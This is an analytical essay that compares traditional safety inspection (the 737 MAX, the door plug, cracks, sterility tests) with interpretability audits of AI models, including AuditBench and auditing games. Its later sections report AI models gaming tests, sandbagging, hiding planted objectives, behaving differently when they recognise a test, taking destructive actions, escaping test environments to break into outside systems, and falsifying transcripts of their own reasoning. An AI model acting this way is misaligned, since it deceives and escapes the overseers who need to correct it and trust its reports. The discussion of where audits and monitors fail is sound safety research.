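In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, including changes to them during certification. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of these systems. It also now approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law prohibits managers from unduly pressuring them.

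These measures closely address the failures in the MAX's certification, but they could do much less about the next serious failure, which began in a factory. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The aircraft had been in service for about two months.

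The NTSB found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody refitted the bolts when it was closed. Boeing's procedure called for a record whenever workers removed a part, and that record would have triggered an inspection. Nobody made the record, so even excellent inspectors would have had no reason to know that the plug needed inspecting.

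In 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not given its workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow this procedure reliably. It named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause, because the FAA had not made sure that Boeing fixed the problem after repeatedly breaking the procedure. In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general had also judged the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems ineffective.

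The 2020 law did lead to one relevant warning, but it came too late. The law set up an expert panel to review safety culture at companies like Boeing. In February 2024, seven weeks after the accident, the panel reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees.

A better test of the law's main purpose would be whether the FAA now notices a dangerous design change that a manufacturer plays down. The door plug provides no evidence on that either way, so none of this shows that the law failed at that purpose.

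### Does inspection prevent harm?

Nearly all the accidents in the earlier sections involved a failed inspection, but these accidents are weak evidence of how often inspections fail. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 engine parts, of which 100 are cracked. They find 95 of the cracked parts and miss five, one of which breaks in flight. Investigators write a report on the part that broke, but not on the 95 that were scrapped. Someone who read only that report would conclude that inspection had failed every time it mattered, even though the inspectors had found 95% of the cracked parts.

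This is a selection problem, because the accident record includes only inspections that failed. A workshop can just as easily make the opposite mistake by counting its successes. It has 95 of them and does not know about the other four cracked parts still in service. Blind trials avoid both errors.

To find out whether inspections prevent injuries, researchers need to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected. A blind trial cannot show this. Comparing all inspected workplaces with all others is misleading because regulators often inspect a workplace after an accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces may look more dangerous even if the inspections help.

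*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used random inspections to measure the effect of inspection on safety. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of businesses in high-hazard industries. The researchers matched 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business.

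That benefit is modest, but random selection makes the evidence for it much more convincing than a collection of accident reports. The inspectors could also order repairs and impose fines, so the study measures the combined effect of inspection and enforcement. As with the audits in Gujarat, information probably helped because someone could act on it. The result concerns common injuries such as falls and cuts. Researchers could not run the same study on reactor accidents, because they are so rare that both groups would almost certainly have none.

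Aviation's long-term record is also encouraging. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

Inspection probably contributed to this, since an industry with worthless inspections would struggle to achieve it, but it was not the only cause. Over the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, better pilot training and instruments that warn of high ground and other aircraft. Most airlines adopted these improvements alongside the new inspection methods, so there is no comparison group, like California's uninspected workplaces, to show how much each one contributed.

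## What interpretability audits of AI models examine and miss

The inspector of United 232's fan disk may never have seen the part of the bore behind a cable. By contrast, an auditor with full access to an AI model can record every number the model computes, exactly and as often as needed. But nobody knows what most of those numbers mean, so the auditor can understand only a small part of the complete record.

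### Recording activity

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of *layers*. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 activations per token. An auditor therefore has about 655 million numbers to examine for a 1,000-token prompt, not counting the intermediate steps inside each layer.

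Activations exist only while the model is processing something, so the auditor has to choose prompts. If a model secretly favours one country in policy discussions, its activations may show no sign of this while it answers questions about cooking. The auditor also usually reads only one or a few layers, because reading them all would take too long.

The *logit lens* gives an auditor a first reading with little computation. A model normally turns the numbers from its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The auditor applies that final step to a middle layer instead, and gets a list of the words the model would be likely to predict from that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a related tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts at intermediate layers by averaging measurements over many positions in a text. In the earlier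 version, some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average. The new version groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the earlier version did.

A clean result from a lens means no alarming word appeared in the list. The lens can miss an idea that no single word expresses. The filter may also remove a real signal along with the noise, and ultrasonic inspectors accept the same trade-off when they ignore echoes below a set strength.

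### Splitting activity into features

A single activation seldom means anything alone, because each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of patterns. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations = (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + … + error

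Most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and auditors search these labelled patterns, called features. A clean result means none of the features active on the chosen prompts had a worrying label. It doesn't cover the error term, features that stayed inactive, or mislabelled features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that its features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations studied in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving an error term of up to 35%. A dangerous concept that seldom appears contributes almost nothing to the variance, so a dictionary of features could account for 99% of the variance and still omit that concept. The unexplained share is therefore not the probability of missing a dangerous concept.

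One informative test of a feature dictionary is to look for concepts that the model certainly has. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million. Boroughs are easy to check because a complete list exists, but nobody has a complete list of a model's dangerous tendencies to compare with the dictionary.

### Training a probe

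Auditors who know what they are looking for can train a *probe*, a simple detector for one property. Anthropic describes the procedure in its 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then act harmfully. The researchers chose a model and a layer, and collected texts labelled as one of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest. They found the direction in the layer's activations that best separated the two kinds. They scored each new text by how far its activations pointed in that direction, and checked the scores against a second set of labelled texts.

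Given one case in which the model was about to act harmfully and one in which it wasn't, these probes gave the harmful case the higher score more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had trained the harmful behaviour into the model themselves, which may have made the signal unusually clear. They also had to guess in advance which difference between texts would be relevant.

A clean result from a probe means that the model's activity did not resemble the examples of the problem in the probe's training set. The probe does not examine other dangers, or the same danger in a different form. Similarly, the ultrasonic method for detecting thermal fatigue at Civaux was less effective on stress corrosion.

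Developers already use probes to detect misuse by customers. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model and cover both the user's message and the model's reply. A system from Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks reads one middle layer and covers only the user's message. In Google DeepMind's tests, known tricks evaded every detection method more than 1% of the time. Neither company's system is designed to detect a model that is itself pursuing a harmful aim.

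### Tracing an answer

A list of active features does not show how the model used them. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced a way to find out. Researchers train a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components imitate parts of the original. They then run a prompt through it and draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas helps activate one for Austin.

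The replacement imitates only the multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token separately. It does not explain attention, which controls what information moves between tokens. The graph also applies to only one prompt.

Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers chose the prompts, so the share might well be lower for the long tasks that models now carry out.

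If a graph contains no worrying step, the auditor has a clean result only for the part of one answer that the graph explains. An auditor who tries 100 prompts, gets 25 good graphs and finds nothing wrong in them has not explained the other 75 answers. Readers would not know this from a summary that mentions only the 25.

### Changing a feature to test the explanation

A graph or a label is a hypothesis that auditors can test by changing the model's activity. If a feature causes a behaviour, suppressing it should weaken that behaviour. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer.

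Researchers found that features for harm and refusal together kept the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised the number of correct answers from 62 to 120 out of 129 (93%), so that feature accounted for 58 of the 67 errors. Something else caused the other nine, or the suppression was too weak to correct them.

This is much better evidence than a plausible label, although Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary. It also shows why gaps in a method matter, because the cause lay in attention, which the original circuit tracing did not explain. An auditor who suppresses a feature and sees no change has tested only that feature on those prompts, and another pathway in the model may produce the same behavior.

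### Translating activity into text

The newest methods turn activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools taught researchers a great deal but did not "speak for themselves". In the new method, one language model describes a set of activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so the description has to contain real information.

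Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it in its written output, so an auditor who read only that output would have missed them.

A clean result here means nothing alarming appeared in the descriptions the auditor read. But the training rewards a good overall match, so it barely penalizes a description for leaving out a faint but important part of the activity. A description can also get some details wrong and still be good enough to rebuild most of the numbers. Such errors are hard to notice in fluent sentences, whereas a page of feature labels looks incomplete.

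*Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so what they reveal depends partly on what the auditor thinks to ask.

### The 2025 auditing game

We don't know how likely any of these methods is to find a defect until someone tests it on a model with a known one. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

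*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams in the game found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched the training data, so the game cannot show how much of their success came from the internals alone.

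Four teams are also too few to give a useful estimate of the detection probability. With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The organisers could not rerun the game with the same people because they now knew the answer.

In another 2025 game, the hidden defect was that some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Teams that could examine only the models' outputs could not identify which models were doing this.

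### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers want. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invented citations about AI safety, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers trained models to have each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

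The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and each set of tools.

| Extra tool for the investigator | Successful audits |
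|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a chat, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester of behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

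The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had milder secrecy training. On models with stronger secrecy training, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any group.

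Sparse autoencoders had one clear success. In a model biased against regulation of AI, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which had shown features related to regulation and criticism of government. With activation oracles, the investigator found it in 14. But this was one of 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed that bias in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

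The results were modest partly because the tools examined so little. The sparse autoencoder tool used 50 general prompts and read only layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. It listed the 50 most active features for each token, then discarded any token whose features did not seem to share a theme. Those prompts might never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One planted behaviour was to cheat at impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Inspectors of the 777's fan blade had likewise seen the crack's signal and attributed it to paint.

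A tool could also distract the investigator from better evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it had Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it otherwise did. It found one model family's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 with the reports. The reports did help it find the habit of agreeing with mistaken users, which it detected in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17.

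Like the piping trials, AuditBench shows that detection depends heavily on the type of defect. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, but in only 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training. If a real audit had the same chances of finding a hidden behaviour, a clean result would lower a 10% chance that one exists to 5.1% in the easy case and 8.0% in the hard one, and the developer would not know which case applied. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of planted defect could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

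However, these figures don't really measure how likely an audit is to find a problem. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the investigator had to make ten guesses, so it could never report that a model was sound. On a sound model, all ten guesses would be false alarms. A human auditor would also have to decide whether to report anything, and would probably miss some behaviours that the investigator identified only on its seventh or eighth guess.

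Other differences could make real detection rates lower or higher. Planted behaviours come from brief extra training, which changes a small and easily recognised part of a model, while dangers that arise gradually in ordinary training may be more spread out and so harder to detect. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator might detect more from the same evidence.

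Developers also test their full audit procedures on planted defects. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audit could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. This test is worth running because an audit that failed it would be useless. But overt sabotage is a very obvious defect, so catching it gives little evidence of how subtle a defect the same audit could detect.

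### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers publish their test results in a *system card* when they release a model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 illustrates what internal evidence can add. In tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's interpretability analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

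The finding affects the choice of remedy. If a model deletes files because it has misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions might help. They are less likely to help if it already registers that the deletion is not allowed. Anthropic still released the model, judging its behaviour roughly comparable to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8 and better than that of other developers' models.

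Anthropic's overall rating of the danger has depended on more than evidence from inside its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased uncertainty. The models' behaviour during testing led to this change. Earlier audits, including their examinations of model internals, had supported a more favourable rating.

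The rating was still "low" in November for the next version, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating. He thought most of Anthropic's decisions about whether a model crosses a risk threshold were good, but complained that, after all the data collection, they come down to "vibes". No published formula turns feature readings into a risk rating, so an outsider cannot tell how much a clean internal result contributed.

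Anthropic (2026) also published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, then revised it three days later to state limits on its coverage that the first version had left out. One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system. Another clarified that the report's discussion covered risks from failures like those already found in this model, not every future alignment risk. Readers of the first version could easily have come away with more confidence than the tests justified.

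*Technical primer* (December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new and their effectiveness and limits as "poorly understood". It adds that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

Developers rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that they will need evidence from inside the model more as this written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

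According to Lindsey, Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as a basis for monitoring its models in use. After an incident, his team also uses internal evidence to work out why a model misbehaved. But it does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigating an incident with them is easier than establishing that a model is safe, because investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly where to look.

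### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently in ordinary use, which would make its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Reading a model's output is not enough to tell how often it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and warned in its card for Mythos 5 that such awareness is not always put into words.

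*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools to measure test awareness in Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator used the tools to examine each transcript from the company's automated audit, and a second model scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made.

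Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Some of the other 57% may also involve test awareness, because a score of 2 to 5 covers both weak evidence of it and awareness with no visible link to the model's actions.

This is one of the most useful findings from an internal audit, because it shows how far to trust a different inspection. But cheema points out that the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The 43% doesn't weaken the audit if the model would have acted the same way in ordinary use, but if it acted better because it had recognised a test, the clean results in those transcripts are poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

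It would also help to know which transcripts were affected. An audit may include thousands of conversations, so losing a random 43% of them would hardly matter. But scenarios about dangerous actions probably look more artificial than ordinary requests. If most of the affected transcripts were scenarios like these, the audit would have lost its most important part, much as Evans Medical's testers missed the contaminated bottles by testing only bottles from the top shelf.

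The scores have an unknown error rate. They depend on the interpretability tools, the investigator's choice of what to read and the second model's judgement. A model with faint or unfamiliar signs of test awareness would get a low score, which would make its good behaviour look more trustworthy than it was.

### Listing every feature

Some researchers have hoped for much stronger assurance than any of these audits provides. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help "set bounds on the range of possible errors". One way to do this would be to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous, which researchers sometimes call *enumerative safety*. The auditor would no longer depend on particular prompts, because the list would include even tendencies that never appeared in a test.

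The argument works only if the list is nearly complete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains one dangerous feature, and auditors always recognise such a feature if it is listed. If the list contains 60% of the model's features, the same share as in the list of boroughs, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a list of more than 99% of the features, the same coverage that any other inspection would need.

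A developer who wants to remove all the dangerous features, not just detect a problem, needs even better coverage. If a model has five of them and each has a 90% chance of being on the list, the chance that all five are on it is only 59%. At 99%, it is 95%. These calculations also assume that dangerous features are as likely to be listed as any others. But dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and a tendency that appears only in unusual circumstances is likely to be rare.

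Checking 34 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take one person more than 280 working years, so auditors have to let AI models write and check the labels. If those models mislabelled one feature in a thousand, 34,000 labels would be wrong.

Even a complete and correct list of features might not be enough, because harmless features can combine into harmful behaviour. A feature for persuasion and one for a user's loneliness are each harmless and probably useful, but a model that used them together to make the user dependent on it would be dangerous. Auditors would also need to check how features interact, and 34 million features form nearly 600 trillion pairs.

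Two of the leading teams have since turned to more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now gives priority to research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

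## Which lessons carry over to AI models

An interpretability audit can fail in each of the ways older inspections did. The auditor can sample too little, overlook a defect, check the wrong thing or depend on evidence the company controls, and managers can then treat the result as permission to release the model. The evidence from AI is much stronger for some of these failures than for others.

### The same failures in AI audits

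Auditors of an AI model sample prompts and layers rather than copies, because every copy of the model is identical. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 prompts with a tool that never misses a particular harmful behaviour, and the tool doesn't detect it. By the rule of three, the behaviour occurs on fewer than 0.1% of such prompts, at 95% confidence. If customers send 100 million similar prompts a day, it could still occur almost 100,000 times a day.

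Customers also use models in ways that are harder to sample. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length.

AuditBench is direct evidence that auditors overlook defects, and some kinds far more often than others. This is the best-supported parallel with the older industries, although researchers planted every defect in the benchmark.

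An auditor can also examine the wrong property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used each patient's healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that using costs would introduce it. An auditor who searched such a model for features representing race might well have found nothing wrong.

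Even a correct reading of a model's activity may not predict what the model does. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting hazard information inside a model and seeing it reflected in the model's output. An auditor who finds such information inside a model therefore can't assume that the model will act on it.

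The danger may also lie outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured, which no examination of the models could have revealed. Anthropic also blamed two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An audit can look for these tendencies, but Anthropic had already described both in earlier system cards, just as the Nimrod's hazard had been listed before the accident.

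*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer may control its public model well but give an internal research model much broader permissions. It may also relax a filter or add a tool after the audit, so customers use a system that nobody examined.

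There is also good evidence that auditors depend on developers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading systems could do little more than send prompts and read the answers. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

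This resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing's analysis more than PIP's fraud, and none of it shows that OpenAI hid anything. But the agents had also tampered with the evidence. They had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

There is least evidence for the step in which a clean audit leads a company to release a model. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a clean interpretability audit led to any of the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic's risk ratings have depended on much more than evidence from inside the model. Companies are certainly under pressure to release. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety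 because falling behind is too damaging. This is an insider's judgement, not a measurement, but FirstEnergy kept Davis-Besse running for a similar reason.

### Cracks have a track record

Engineers can plan for a missed crack because they can measure how fast cracks grow. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until the developer changes them, so the danger changes in jumps rather than gradually. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that appeared in early 2023 and made several copies of a language model work through multi-step plans. People had assumed that models that only produced text could not do this, so no internal audit had tested for it.

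Nobody can calculate a safe interval between audits from a history like that. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the Changed Product Rule, and the 737 MAX showed how much such a rule depends on someone noticing that a change matters.

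New cracks also resemble earlier ones, so trial organisers can check a laboratory-grown crack by comparing its echo with that of a crack from a real reactor. AI researchers have no collection of models that became dangerous on their own, so they cannot check whether planted defects look like real ones. The incidents of 2026 are a start, and Anthropic planned to have METR review the ones that involved its models. But researchers can learn little about other dangers from a few cases, mostly from cybersecurity tests. They also cannot calculate a detection rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many similar tendencies an audit would have caught.

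Finally, an AI model, unlike a crack in an airframe, may change its behaviour when it is inspected. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, tried to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Another study they cite showed that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities if someone prompts or trains them to. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

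Henry argues that a model which behaves differently when watched does not obviously defeat an auditor who reads its internal activity. That is an advantage over testing behaviour alone. But if the model detects a test and behaves well, the auditor reads the activity that produced the good behaviour. The auditor then has to find signs in that activity that the model detected the test, or find a prompt that the model treats as ordinary use.

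Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as so new that traditional safety methods do not apply. They have a good case when it comes to organisations, since deadlines, poor records and commercial pressure work much the same way in any industry. But detection rates carry over from a trial to real use only if the defects in both are alike, and nobody has yet shown that they are for AI models.

### Copies, reruns and planted defects

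In other ways, models are much easier to study than metal or medicines. An auditor can run a model a million times without damaging it, while a sterility test uses up the vial. AuditBench ran 896 audits with each set of tools, 16 on each of its 56 models, whereas the teams in PINC's pipe trial had at most 27 cracks to find.

Those reruns measure very well how much an audit's result depends on luck, but they do not add new kinds of defect. AuditBench has 14 behaviours however many times the investigator runs. Inspectors must find 29 out of 29 cracks to demonstrate 90% detection. Applying that rule to AI audits would require 29 different defects of comparable difficulty, rather than 29 attempts at the same one.

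Auditors can also rerun a prompt with a single feature changed. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that most influenced him.

Because a model is copied exactly, a defect that auditors miss is in every copy and reaches every user at once, whereas a cracked fan disk endangers one aircraft. An audit before release is therefore more like approving an aircraft's design than checking one aircraft. Copies help investigators, however, only if the developer keeps the model and lets them use it, which did not happen after the Hugging Face break-in.

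### One layer of defence or a final test

Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now sees it as one useful layer among several. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". ("Misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

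An audit that finds danger can provide much stronger evidence than one that finds none. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and an audit flags 20% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. If the audit flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 69%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 8.2%. A flag is strong evidence here because false alarms are rare, but researchers have not established a low false-alarm rate for most interpretability tools.

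Nanda's main argument is that interpretability should face the same scrutiny as tests of behaviour. People distrust those tests because a deceptive model could pass them, but interpretability tools also make errors, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he thinks making the systems that come before it safer would be enough to justify the investment.

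His layers help most if they miss different things. Two layers that each find half of the dangerous models will together find three-quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same ones. AuditBench offers some evidence that different methods miss different things. Internal tools exposed one bias that chat alone nearly always missed, but they missed another that text-based tools exposed.

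In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he expects such scans to become a key part of deciding how to release the most capable models. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The company looks very unlikely to meet that goal, since Lindsey's team there still does not consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's longer forecast, that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic within five to ten years, could still come true.

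Amodei's best argument is that interpretability readings can serve as an independent test of a model if developers never train on them. Developers train models to behave well, so good behaviour might show only that a model has learned to look good. He therefore warns developers against training a model to produce reassuring readings, and against repeatedly changing the training in response to the readings.

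Suppose developers audit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and find 70 of the dangerous ones. If they scrap those 70, 30 of the remaining 930 models are dangerous, or 3.2%. But suppose they instead retrain the 70 until they pass the audit, and this removes the danger in half of them and hides it in the other half. All 1,000 models now pass, but 65 of them, or 6.5%, are dangerous. The pre-1998 sterility rules had a similar weakness, because a second test gave contaminated batches another chance to pass.

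*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is more pessimistic. It warns that interpretability research might do more harm than good, partly by giving people a false sense of understanding and control. A persuasive picture of a model's features can make people feel that they understand the model long before anyone can guarantee its behaviour. AI does not yet have accident reports like those on Davis-Besse or the Nimrod to show how often this happens, but those cases make the warning credible.

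Every inspection is partial, and regulators would never have approved an aircraft if they had insisted on a complete one. That interpretability explains only part of a model is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it, but relying on a clean result needs more justification. Manufacturers and airlines can rely on partial inspections because their engineers know roughly what the inspections miss, and something else protects people from it. A manufacturer can release a batch of medicine after testing 20 vials because validation has already made contamination very unlikely. An airline can accept an inspection that misses some cracks because it will inspect again before they become dangerous.

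### Whether release should wait for understanding

Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should not require an explanation of how an AI works inside before authorising it in areas such as medicine and credit. They accept that internal evidence is useful, but call it the "open-box fallacy" to make such evidence the decisive condition for use. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain, and rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

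They propose that each use of a model should require six things: a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a responsible organisation, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. If any is missing, the use would not go ahead, however good the others are. Under this rule, an impressive audit of a model's internals could not make up for a lack of monitoring.

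The analogy with surgeons works well for a model that reads scans or assesses loans, where mistakes are visible and usually limited. It works less well for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Surgeons resemble earlier surgeons, and a hospital can stop a bad one after a few poor results, but withdrawing a model's approval after a catastrophe is too late. There is therefore a stronger case for using evidence from inside such a model when deciding whether to approve it.

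The six items could also become a paperwork exercise. Konrad and colleagues record each one as present or absent, and would judge monitoring by whether a statistically valid plan exists. BAE Systems produced a safety case for the Nimrod that was worth very little.

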